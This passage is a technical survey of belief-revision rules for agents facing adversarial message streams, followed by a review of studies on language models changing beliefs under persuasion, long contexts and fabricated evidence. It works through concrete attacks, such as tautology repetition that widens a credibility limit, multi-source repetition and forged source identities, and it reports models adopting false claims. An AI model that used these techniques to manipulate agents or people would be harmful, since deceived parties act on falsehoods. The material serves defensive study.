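Against a free adversary, an agent that satisfies the success postulate has no stable beliefs except logical truths. Any stronger guarantee requires a rule that sometimes rejects an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as non-prioritized belief change. Some of these rules reject certain inputs outright, and others give each input limited weight. All of them block or delay some true corrections as well as lies.

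### Core beliefs

David Makinson proposed *screened revision* in 1997. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a pre-processor determines from a priori considerations whether to revise at all, and a second operation then revises in a way that protects the a priori material. *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* (Booth, 2005) extends this idea to streams of inputs. The agent has *core beliefs*, which ordinary inputs cannot overturn. It applies AGM revision when an input is consistent with the core, and otherwise keeps the beliefs it had.

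An agent that screens inputs this way can still lose its core beliefs. In Booth's counterexample, an agent believes p, its only core belief is "p or q", and it hears ¬p. The input is consistent with the core, so the agent accepts it. If the agent uses the AGM rule that discards all old beliefs whenever an input contradicts them, it loses "p or q" and believes only ¬p and its consequences. To prevent this, the agent must rank every world that satisfies the core strictly ahead of every world that does not.

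A simple rule meets this condition. Let C be the set of worlds in which all the core beliefs are true.

1. If no world in C satisfies the input, the agent leaves its ordering unchanged.
2. If some world in C satisfies the input, the agent applies natural, restrained or lexicographic revision to the worlds in C, and keeps all other worlds behind them in their old order.

We can prove by induction that the core survives every stream. We show that after n inputs, every world in C is strictly ahead of every world outside C. This holds for n = 0 because the agent starts with such an ordering. Suppose it holds after n inputs. If the agent refuses the next input, the ordering stays the same. If the agent accepts it, only the order inside C changes. Either way the claim holds after n + 1 inputs, so it holds for every n. The worlds in first place therefore always belong to C, and the agent always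 believes everything in the core.

The proof makes no assumption about the content, order or number of the inputs, so the guarantee holds against the free adversary. Booth points out that hearing the contrary claim a billion times has the same effect as hearing it once. If the rule also satisfies a version of C2 limited to inputs that the core permits, a refused input has no effect on how the agent responds to later ordinary inputs. The adversary can still use Liberatore's recipe to put the worlds inside C into any strict order.

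The rule rejects every true statement that contradicts the core. If the purchasing agent's core beliefs include p, "the supplier is genuine", and the supplier is a fraud, honest evidence will never make the agent give up p.

A core belief can also help the adversary when it links one subject to another. Suppose the supplier appears on the registry, and the agent's only core belief is "if the registry is accurate, the supplier is genuine". An honest informant reports ¬p. The agent accepts this and, because of the core, concludes that the registry is inaccurate. The supplier then sends q, "the registry is accurate". The only world in C that satisfies q is pq, so the agent trusts the supplier again, although nobody has told it to. Without the core, a lexicographic agent with the same starting order would have accepted q and gone on believing that the supplier was a fraud. (A natural or restrained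 agent would have trusted the supplier again even without the core.)

### Changing the core

Booth adds a second kind of input, the *core input*, which the agent always accepts and which can revise the core. Core inputs might come from a source the agent considers highly reliable, such as its own direct observations. An adversary that can pass off its messages as core inputs therefore regains all the influence it had under the success postulate.

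A core input can also lead the agent to accept an ordinary input it had refused. In Booth's example, your six-year-old son says he had lunch at school with King Gustav, and you dismiss the story. The television news then reports that the king visited a local school that day. If you treat the news as a core input, and you rejected the story only because you thought the king doesn't visit schools, you should now believe your son. Booth calls this *retro-success*. In his construction, the agent's state consists of a list of all the ordinary inputs it has received and a list of all the core inputs, so it includes even the statements the agent refused.

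An honest message can therefore cause an agent to believe a lie it had earlier refused. Suppose the purchasing agent has both p and q in its core and refuses an email claiming ¬p. The firm's auditor then reports, as a core input, that the registry is inaccurate. If the revised core contains ¬q but no longer settles whether the supplier is genuine, retro-success makes the agent believe the email. Without the email, it would have kept trusting the supplier. This is the right result if the email came from an honest whistleblower, but a competitor could have sent the same email.

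### Credible worlds

*Credibility limited revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) gives five constructions for an agent that does not always accept its inputs. *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012) adapts the most restricted of these to orderings of worlds. An agent that can reject inputs might believe Agathe when she says she is having lunch with her father today, but not Bruno when he says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II, because Bruno's claim is too far from what the agent already believes.

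In this version, the agent has a set of *credible* worlds, which includes all its first-place worlds, and it ranks only those. If at least one credible world satisfies an input, the agent accepts the input and believes what is true in the most plausible credible worlds that satisfy it. Otherwise its beliefs stay the same. Booth and colleagues prove that an agent behaves this way exactly when it satisfies six postulates, none of which mentions credibility. One requires that after any input the agent either believes the input or keeps its old beliefs. Another requires that if the agent would accept A, it would also accept anything that follows from A.

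If the set of credible worlds never changes, the induction for core beliefs applies with the credible worlds in place of C. The agent keeps believing whatever is true in all of them, regardless of the input stream, and can never come to believe a truth that holds in none of them.

The rule also resists attempts to hide a non-credible claim by joining it to a credible one with "or". Booth and colleagues show that if A is credible and B is not, the agent responds to "A or B" as it would to A alone. For example, if an adversary writes "either the registry is inaccurate or the supplier is a fraud" to an agent for which fraud is not credible, the agent concludes that the registry is inaccurate.

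Joining claims with "and" is more dangerous, because the agent refuses the whole conjunction if no credible world satisfies it. An adversary that can tamper with an honest warning could make the agent reject all of it by adding one incredible detail, without persuading the agent of anything.

### Can an attacker widen the limit?

A fixed set of credible worlds may be wrong from the start, so a designer may want it to change with experience. Booth and colleagues give an example of a rule that expands the set. After each input, even one the agent refuses, a world becomes credible if it satisfies the input and differs from some credible world in exactly one basic statement. The new worlds rank as less plausible than those that were already credible.

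Suppose pq is the purchasing agent's only credible world. An adversary can make the agent believe ¬p¬q in four messages.

| Message | Response | Credible worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p¬q | Refuses | pq |
| ¬p | Refuses | pq, ¬pq |
| ¬p¬q | Refuses | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q |
| ¬p¬q | Accepts | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q |

The agent's beliefs do not change until the last message, so a log of its beliefs would suggest that the limit was working.

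The adversary can extend the limit without the agent refusing anything. A tautology such as "the supplier is genuine or he isn't" is true in every world, so under this rule it makes credible every world that is one step beyond the limit. It changes no beliefs and looks harmless. With ten basic statements, repeating the tautology ten times makes all 1,024 worlds credible, whatever the initial limit. The agent will then accept any lie the adversary sends.

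Later inputs can't reverse this, because the postulates that Booth and colleagues adopt for repeated revision imply that accepting an input never removes a credible world, and under this rule refusing an input doesn't either. They recognise that the postulates strongly constrain the set of credible worlds, and suggest giving the agent an explicit set of credible statements so that designers can choose among more policies. The postulates apply only when the agent accepts the earlier input, so a designer must decide separately what a refusal should do.

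Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021) examine such policies in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*. Under their rules, which they call *dynamic-limited*, the agent ranks a set of worlds that need not contain all the worlds compatible with its present beliefs. Both the set and the ranking may change with each input. The *scope* is the set of statements that the agent would believe immediately after receiving them, and the paper gives six conditions on how the scope may change.

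| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure conservatism | Refusing an input removes nothing from the scope |
| Failure reticence | Refusing an input adds nothing to the scope |
| Success conservatism | Accepting an input removes nothing from the scope |
| Success reticence | Accepting an input adds nothing to the scope |
| Denial of contrary | After accepting A, the agent refuses anything that contradicts A |
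| Change of mind | After refusing A, the agent accepts A if it hears it again at once |

If a rule satisfies both failure reticence and success reticence, the scope never grows, whatever the agent hears. By induction, a statement outside the scope at the start stays outside it, and no stream can make the agent believe it. The rule in the previous example violates both conditions. Its scope grew when the agent refused messages in the four-message attack and when the agent accepted tautologies in the other.

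A rule with change of mind gives almost no protection, because the adversary only has to say everything twice.

Denial of contrary protects whichever claim arrives first, so an adversary benefits from speaking first rather than last, as it would under lexicographic revision. In Sauerwald and colleagues' example, an agent believes that Karl the camel has one or two humps, learns that he has two, and then refuses to believe that he has none. If the rule also satisfies both reticence conditions, the refusal is permanent. A purchasing agent that accepts the lie ¬p under such a rule will never accept the correction p.

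Sauerwald and colleagues also define *inherence-limited* revision, in which the set of ranked worlds is the same in every state. No attacker can widen the set, and the agent needs to store far fewer than 2ⁿ worlds. The agent may start with beliefs that fit worlds outside the set, perhaps because they came from a faulty sensor, and revision is supposed to replace them with more reasonable ones. As a result, the agent can lose a belief even when the input is consistent with everything it believes. Suppose it believes that the registry is accurate (q), has no opinion on whether the supplier is genuine (p), and ranks only the worlds ¬pq and p¬q. If it hears that the supplier is genuine, it concludes that the registry is inaccurate, because p¬q is the only ranked world that satisfies the input.

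### Trusting a source only on what it can tell apart

The rules so far depend on an input's content and, at most, on whether it counts as a core input. Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter's *trust-sensitive revision* takes into account who sent the input. For each source, the agent divides the worlds into groups, putting two worlds in the same group if it does not trust the source to tell them apart. When the source asserts A, the agent revises by the statement that the actual world is in a group containing at least one A-world.

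Suppose a registry clerk knows about the registry but not about suppliers. The agent groups worlds by whether the registry is accurate (q), with pq and ¬pq in one group and p¬q and ¬p¬q in the other. If the clerk says only that the supplier is a fraud (¬p), both groups contain a world that fits, so the agent learns nothing. If the clerk says "the supplier is a fraud and the registry is inaccurate", only the second group contains a world that fits, so the agent accepts that the registry is inaccurate but ignores the accusation. A credibility limit would make the agent accept or refuse the whole message.

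After this translation, no input from the clerk can separate pq from ¬pq, or p¬q from ¬p¬q. C1 and C2 therefore preserve the relative order of the worlds in each pair, as they did against an adversary limited to certain basic statements. With several sources, they preserve the relative order of any two worlds that none of the sources can separate.

The clerk may still influence what the agent believes about suppliers. In the earlier attack on a conditional belief, a competitor left the agent with the order pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q, ¬pq. If the clerk then says that the registry is inaccurate, which is within the clerk's competence, the agent concludes that the supplier is a fraud. Trust-sensitive revision limits the distinctions a source can draw, but the agent's own ordering determines what the agent concludes from them.

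This rule shuts out true corrections from a source speaking outside its subject. If the clerk happens to know that the supplier is a fraud, the agent will not learn it from the clerk. The rule also depends on accurate records of where each input came from. An adversary that can forge the name of a better-trusted source gets that source's finer groups. Experiments are needed to determine whether software can keep those records intact.

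### When repetition eventually wins

The improvement rule that Schwind and colleagues use is one of the *improvement operators*, a family of gradual rules that Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez introduced in 2008. Delgrande restates the postulates for these operators in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*. The central postulate requires that an agent in any state will believe any statement after hearing it enough times. The others require the whole run of repetitions, treated as a single revision, to behave much like AGM revision.

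Suppose the purchasing agent uses Schwind and colleagues' rule with x = 1, so each input pushes the worlds it contradicts back one rank relative to the others. If the agent starts by believing p with firmness 2, three emails claiming ¬p are enough to make it believe ¬p.

| World | Start | After one ¬p | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p¬q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
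| ¬pq | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬p¬q | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the first email, the agent believes the same things as before but is one step closer to changing its mind. After the second, it has no opinion about the supplier or the registry, and after the third, it believes the supplier is a fraud. In general, a belief with firmness f takes f + 1 repetitions to reverse.

Under an improvement operator, an adversary can overturn any belief B that is not a logical truth by repeating ¬B until the agent believes it. The advantage is that an honest informant can also correct a false belief by repeating the truth often enough, unless the adversary keeps repeating the lie more often. Booth and colleagues suggest combining this approach with a credibility limit, so that the agent would still refuse an incredible input but would let it change the ordering slightly. This could soften a mistaken limit, but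 an adversary might also use these small changes to gradually weaken the limit.

### Delgrande's probabilistic model

Delgrande gets similar behaviour from probability theory. Each world has a probability, and the agent has a confidence level c. We collect worlds from the most probable down, adding equally probable worlds together, until their total probability is at least c. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. This avoids the inconsistency that can arise when an agent believes every statement with probability above c. In a large lottery, that agent would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that some ticket will win.

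Each input A has a reliability r, the probability that the source reports A when A is true, and also the probability that it reports ¬A when A is false. Delgrande assumes that r lies strictly between 0.5 and 1 and that observations are independent. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each world where A is true by r and of every other world by 1 − r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

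His example has three basic statements, a, b and c, a confidence level of 0.9, and a starting probability of 0.5 for a. An observation of a with reliability 0.8 raises its probability to 0.8. At this point the agent believes "a or b" but not a. A second observation raises the probability of a to about 0.94, and the agent then believes a.

Delgrande proves that this always happens eventually if A starts with any probability above zero. Each repetition multiplies the odds of A by r/(1 − r), which is greater than one, so the probability of A approaches 1. If A starts with probability zero, it stays at zero, and hearing A never changes the agent's beliefs. Setting the probability of A to zero therefore has the same effect as placing the denial of A in a permanent core, and if A is true, the agent can never come to believe it.

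The model violates most of the AGM postulates, and some of the violations matter for security. In one of Delgrande's examples, the confidence level is 0.9 and the four worlds have these probabilities:

| World | At first | After b with reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both true | 0.46 | 0.802 |
| Only a true | 0.46 | 0.089 |
| Only b true | 0.06 | 0.105 |
| Neither true | 0.02 | 0.004 |

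The agent believes a and has no opinion about b. It then hears b, which is compatible with everything it believes. Afterwards it believes b but no longer believes a, whose probability has fallen from 0.92 to about 0.89. Repeating b does not restore the belief in a, because the probability that both are true never rises above about 0.885. An adversary could therefore remove a belief without contradicting it.

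The agent can also gain a new belief about a different subject when it hears something it already believes. In another example, the agent believes a but not b, because it needs two worlds to reach its confidence level. When it hears a again, the world where a and b are both true reaches the level alone, so the agent comes to believe b, although nobody mentioned b. Delgrande shows that the agent can avoid this particular effect by also keeping any world that it previously considered possible and that fits the new input.

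If the reliability r is close enough to 1 that every world where the input is true becomes more probable than every world where it is false, the result is lexicographic revision, discussed earlier. The value of r alone can therefore determine whether the agent changes its mind after one message or hundreds.

### The arithmetic of repetition

The following derivation applies Delgrande's formula to sources of different reliability; he does not give these figures himself. Suppose the agent is considering a statement A with two possible values, true and false. Its odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of ¬A. An input A with reliability r multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). If we take logarithms, it adds

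w(r) = ln(r/(1 − r))

to the log-odds, and an input ¬A subtracts the same amount. The agent starts undecided, with log-odds of zero, and hears A four times from trusted sources with reliability 0.9. This adds 4 × ln 9 ≈ 8.79, which gives A a probability of about 99.98%. The table shows how many opposing inputs bring the probability of A below one half.

| Reliability of the opposing inputs | Weight of each | Number needed |
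|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 44 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

Forty-four messages from a source that is right 55% of the time outweigh four from sources that are right 90% of the time. If an adversary can send messages freely, it can offset a cut in a channel's reliability from 0.6 to 0.51 by sending ten times as many. At exactly 0.5, each message has zero weight and the channel cannot change any probability. All the agent's beliefs, and its whole ordering, are then stable against a stream of any length from that channel, but the agent also learns nothing from true corrections that arrive the same way.

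Setting r below 0.5, a case Delgrande's assumption that r exceeds 0.5 excludes, creates a new weakness. At 0.45 the weight is about −0.20, so each message moves the agent away from what the message asserts. An adversary that knows this can assert the reverse of what it wants the agent to believe. In the example, 44 messages asserting that A is true would overturn the four trusted inputs that also asserted it. A designer who wants the agent to ignore a channel should therefore set the channel's weight to zero.

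The neutral reliability depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose the question has k possible answers, such as which of k bank accounts belongs to the supplier. The source names the right one with probability r, and otherwise names each wrong one with equal probability, (1 − r)/(k − 1). When it names an account, the odds of that account against any other are multiplied by

r(k − 1)/(1 − r).

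This equals 1 when r = 1/k, so the neutral reliability is 1/k, or 0.1 with ten accounts. If a designer assigned an untrusted channel a reliability of 0.5, believing this made it harmless, each of its messages would have a factor of 9, the same as a source with reliability 0.9 has on a yes-or-no question. A trusted source with reliability 0.9 has a factor of 81 here, so nine messages from the untrusted channel, all naming the adversary's account, would outweigh four from trusted sources.

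### Counting messages or counting sources

These totals are correct only if the messages are independent, meaning that once we know whether A is true, one message doesn't help us predict the next. This assumption is reasonable for a sensor with random errors, but it fails for an adversary, which decides once what to claim and can then repeat it any number of times. If the second message would repeat the first whether or not A is true, it gives no further evidence about A, so its correct weight is zero.

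If the agent counts each source only once, a source with reliability 0.55 can shift the log-odds by at most 0.20, however many messages it sends. To outweigh the four trusted inputs, the adversary then needs 44 sources that the agent treats as separate. Needing that many identities hinders the attack if each one requires, say, a verified company registration, but not if an email account is enough.

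Counting a source only once also discards real information. If an official checks a registry afresh each month, each check provides new evidence, even if the answer never changes. The agent needs to know whether a message contains a new observation or repeats an old one, and a dishonest source will claim that every message is new. Booth similarly considers it reasonable that endless repetition never loosens core beliefs if a single source is "just repeating itself".

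A less drastic remedy is to allow for the possibility that someone has captured the channel. To continue the derivation, suppose there is a probability h that an adversary controls the channel and always sends ¬A. Otherwise the messages are independent and have reliability r. After n messages that all say ¬A, the odds of ¬A are multiplied by

(h + (1 − h)rⁿ) / (h + (1 − h)(1 − r)ⁿ).

The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least h, so the factor cannot exceed 1/h. With h = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the factor is about 67 after three messages, 36 after ten and 1.5 after fifty. More repetition eventually makes the claim less convincing, because an honest source with a 10% error rate would almost certainly contradict itself within fifty messages.

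If the four trusted inputs come from separate sources whose honesty is not in doubt, they multiply the odds of A by 9⁴, or 6,561. No number of inputs from a single suspect channel can outweigh them, and the adversary would have to capture at least three such channels to do so. But the same limit applies to an honest channel, so if the four trusted sources are all wrong, one truthful informant cannot correct them, however many reports it sends.

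We could also avoid counting messages by letting each input set the final probability of A, a method Delgrande describes as Jeffrey's rule. If the agent receives an input that sets the probability of A to 0.8 twice in a row, the second has no effect. An adversary therefore gains nothing by repeating a message, but a single message is enough to set the probability to any value the agent allows that source to set.

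An agent that counts each source once still needs a rule for when a source contradicts its earlier statement. If the agent keeps the first statement, an honest source cannot correct its own mistake, but if it keeps the latest, an adversary that takes over a trusted account can use a single message to replace everything the real owner said about A.

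## Experiments on language models revising beliefs within one conversation

The rules discussed so far operate on an ordering or a set of ranks that a designer can inspect. A language model has no such ordering or ranks. It is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During a conversation, its trained parameters usually stay fixed, and only its *context*, the text it has received, grows. Its answers might still fit together as if they came from a stored ordering. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved a similar result for AGM agents, and experiments can test whether language models behave this way.

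### What an experimenter can measure

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a language model, and we want to know whether it believes that the supplier is genuine. We can ask it, or ask how confident it is. We can look instead at the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token. We can train a *probe*, a small classifier meant to detect from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Or we can give the model a payment tool and see whether it pays.

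A model's statements and actions often change by different amounts. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compares what models said with the actions they chose. After debates with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions, while 40.0% of its actions implied a different position than before. For GPT-5, the figures were 54.7% and 40.6%. The researchers add that a model's internal belief, if it has one, need not match either its statements or its actions.

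Asking a model about its confidence can change the belief we are trying to measure. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had six models give a confidence score with each answer while another party tried to persuade them of something false. Average resistance was lower than when they gave answers alone in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points, though the two least resistant models mostly became more resistant.

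Token probabilities avoid that problem, but they describe replies to one prompt and can change with its wording. Probes don't depend on a reply, but two probes can give different estimates for the same model because each depends on the examples and method that researchers use to train it. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, likewise find that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers do not necessarily occur together.

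It also matters whether we ask all our questions in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests, first in separate conversations and then within a single one, whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that nobody could use them to build a set of bets on which the model is certain to lose money overall. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit them, so coherence within one conversation is weaker evidence of a lasting state than coherence across several.

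No single measure can therefore be treated as the model's belief. When two studies reach different conclusions about how stable a model's beliefs are, they may have measured different things.

### Testing the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests language models directly against the theory of belief revision. Each of its 2,400 synthetic scenarios gives a model some information, then new information that may contradict it. The benchmark checks the result against six postulates for single revisions and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated ones. The test covered seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering.

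All seven models accepted the new information (success) and avoided contradicting themselves (consistency) at high rates. But they systematically violated two other requirements, inclusion and the stability of unrelated beliefs, which the benchmark calls preservation.

These violations are weaker evidence against a stored ordering than they may seem. A model violates inclusion if it is told that a supplier has moved abroad and concludes that deliveries will slow down, even though this doesn't strictly follow. People constantly draw conclusions like this, many of which are right.

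None of the eight AGM postulates requires unrelated beliefs to stay stable, and even Spohn's conditionalisation can change them. A model that fails this test may therefore still have a definite ordering, though not one we would want.

Repeated revision produced two further failures. The models kept information after it was retracted in the scenario (*belief inertia* in the benchmark's terminology), and they gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect (*collateral damage*). Making a model generally more or less willing to revise its beliefs would reduce one error at the risk of increasing the other.

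o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than the standard chat models but deteriorated faster as revisions accumulated. A developer who tested only one revision at a time could thus pick the model that is worse at handling a long stream.

### Stability among a model's own beliefs

A model may be equally sure of two statements yet give one up much more easily. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) try to measure this difference in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's Humean Thesis, on which a belief must stay sufficiently probable when we condition on any statement that the agent does not disbelieve. For example, a model might be about as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but its belief about Oslo is less stable if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

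Leitgeb's condition is all-or-nothing, so the researchers turn it into a fraction. Let P be something the model believes, let X be the set of other statements it does not disbelieve, and let t be a threshold for belief. The *graded stability* of P is

γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X).

Dies and colleagues train a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither from the model's internal activity. They treat "true" as belief and "neither" as suspended judgement. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigns to any belief. To estimate Pr(P | x), they give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and use the probability of "true" that a similar probe assigns to it.

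An AGM agent would score 1 on every belief. If it does not disbelieve x, then x is consistent with its beliefs, and the vacuity postulate requires it to keep all of them when it learns x. A score below 1 means that the agent would drop the belief after learning some input it did not disbelieve, as can happen in Delgrande's model.

The study covers 12 openly available models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, three each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, released between February 2024 and March 2025. The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.71 for statements about what drugs treat and 0.74 for word definitions. Taken at face value, these scores show that the models depart noticeably from AGM.

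But the scores depend heavily on the method. Under the logic of conditionals that the researchers adopt, coherent estimates never give "Given x, P" a higher probability of "true" than P alone. The weakest belief is exactly at the threshold, so with fully coherent estimates it would score 0 whatever x was. Another estimator in the same study, which rescales the probabilities, gives scores that are mostly close to 1. The two methods agree more on how beliefs rank by stability than on the scores, and Dies and colleagues place more trust in the ranking.

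The ranking seems to carry information. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in stability, and the remaining variation was positively correlated in 99.0% of the comparisons between pairs of models. The same statements therefore tended to be unusually fragile across models. This could be because of how the models organise their beliefs, or because all the models were tested with the same statements and probe.

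Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, asked the model to judge each true or false, and challenged each judgement three times, as a disagreeing user would. After each challenge they recorded how much the probability of the original answer had changed.

| Result | Finding |
|---|---|
| Settings (12 models, 3 subjects) where less stable beliefs moved more on average | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
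| Median difference in movement per challenge | 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the subject |
| Settings where the 95% confidence interval was entirely positive | 11 of 36 |
| Settings where it was entirely negative | 1 of 36 |

The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small and, in most settings, uncertain. Movement also includes increases in support, so it does not measure how often a model gave in. The prediction concerns mild pressure from a user. An adversary would send statements that contradict what the model believes, whereas γ covers only statements the model does not disbelieve.

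### Long conversations and long documents

Geng and colleagues studied what happens to a model's positions as its context fills up. They recorded a model's position on a question, had it carry out a task, and asked the question again. In two of the tasks, a model from a different family tried to change the first model's position, either in a debate of several rounds or through ten rounds of persuasion. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, with three runs for each pair of models. In the other two tasks, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic on the web, and the questions came from a set of 51 survey items.

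The table gives the percentage of positions that changed. The first figure in each cell is for stated positions and the second for actions. The persuasion column shows the results when the persuader relied on factual information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
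| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 shifted most under deliberate persuasion but comparatively little when it read or did research. Resistance to one kind of exposure is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to another. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on, so a short test would underestimate the effect on an agent's actions.

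These rates measure change, not error. Many of the moral and political questions have no agreed answer, and a model that changes its mind after hearing a good argument has not obviously made a mistake. The shifts after reading are more worrying, because the model's stated positions tended to move towards the politics of the text even though nobody was arguing with it.

To find out which parts of the texts caused this, Geng and colleagues took six of the texts and masked the sentences most closely related to each of ten survey topics. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90.0% of cases, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. With progressive texts, masking lowered the rate from 70.0% to 53.4%. For DeepSeek V3.1, masking 200 sentences lowered the rate for conservative texts but raised it for progressive ones.

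The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information on the topic. That is plausible but not settled. They chose the most relevant sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss an argument that bears on a topic without mentioning it. Grok 4 also changed its position in 76.7% to 90.0% of cases when it read only those sentences from the conservative texts.

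If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for every rule in the earlier sections. Each rule takes one statement as input, which an agent can reject or give little weight. If the overall tone of a book on another subject shifts a model's view of plastic bags, the model has no particular statement to reject.

### Fabricated evidence

A false claim without evidence usually fails to convince a capable model. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the claim comes with supporting evidence that is hard to disprove. The study used GPT-4.1 to distort genuine news stories into 4,800 false claims at three levels of subtlety, and to write and repeatedly revise fabricated evidence for them. The tested models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings for the subtlest claims.

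| Model | Claim alone | With fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0%. This percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so a one-point rise from the bottom counts as 100%. The average scores show more clearly that every model went from doubting the subtlest claims to leaning towards them, and that GPT-5 moved almost two points out of a possible four.

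The quality of the evidence affected the models' beliefs, and the evidence convinced them only after it was revised. First drafts had little effect, and they lowered GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest claims from 1.94 to 1.72. Qwen-turbo believed the false claims more when it reasoned before answering. The researchers attribute this to the model working out the consequences of the evidence instead of checking it against its existing knowledge.

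The evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked the models 800 advice-seeking questions with and without the evidence. GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations, and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%.

How the models should have responded is less clear. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and an agent that gave such evidence no weight would also ignore genuine reports that look the same. A model that raises its rating may be revising reasonably after misjudging the source's reliability, which is hard to assess from the text alone.

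Wan and colleagues propose a defence in which another model reads the evidence, infers what the writer is trying to achieve, and attaches a warning. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, so it may have been unusually good at spotting the fabrication. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the warnings, the rating fell only to 3.51.

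All the claims in these tests are false, so a warning that made models doubt everything would score as well as one that singled out fabrications. Telling the two apart would require running the same warning system on genuine evidence for true claims. The researchers' check that a model can detect supportive intent does not separate them, because honest evidence is also intended to support something.

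### Persuasion over several turns

Huang and colleagues tracked when a model changes its answer under persuasion. They used 1,236 yes-or-no items covering general knowledge, medicine and whether a text contains hidden hate speech. GPT-4o generated up to four turns of persuasion towards the wrong answer. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate prompt and read the answer from the token probabilities. They kept this check out of the conversation so that it could not influence the next turn.

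Their *robustness* score is the percentage of items on which persuasion had not turned a correct answer into a wrong one by the fourth turn. The table shows the scores for basic appeals, before the researchers varied the apparent source, the wording or the model's instructions.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
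| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one on general knowledge but much worse on the other two subjects. Most models were least robust on medical questions. Llama 3.2-3B made 82.5% of its belief changes at the first persuasive turn.

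The robustness score favours models that start with more wrong answers. It divides by all the items, including those the model got wrong before any persuasion, which cannot lower the score. A model that got every item wrong at the start would score 100%.

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers despite persuasion raised its average robustness from 60.1% to 95.0%, and extra training on examples of failure raised it to 98.6%. The same kind of training barely helped Llama 3.3-70B, whose robustness rose from 13.1% to 13.7%, although the instruction alone raised it to 39.2%.

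In every training example, the model had been right and the persuader wrong. A model could do well on a test made up of such cases by learning to reject whatever a user argues. The researchers checked that the trained models still answered most questions correctly before any persuasion, but that does not show whether the models would accept a true correction.

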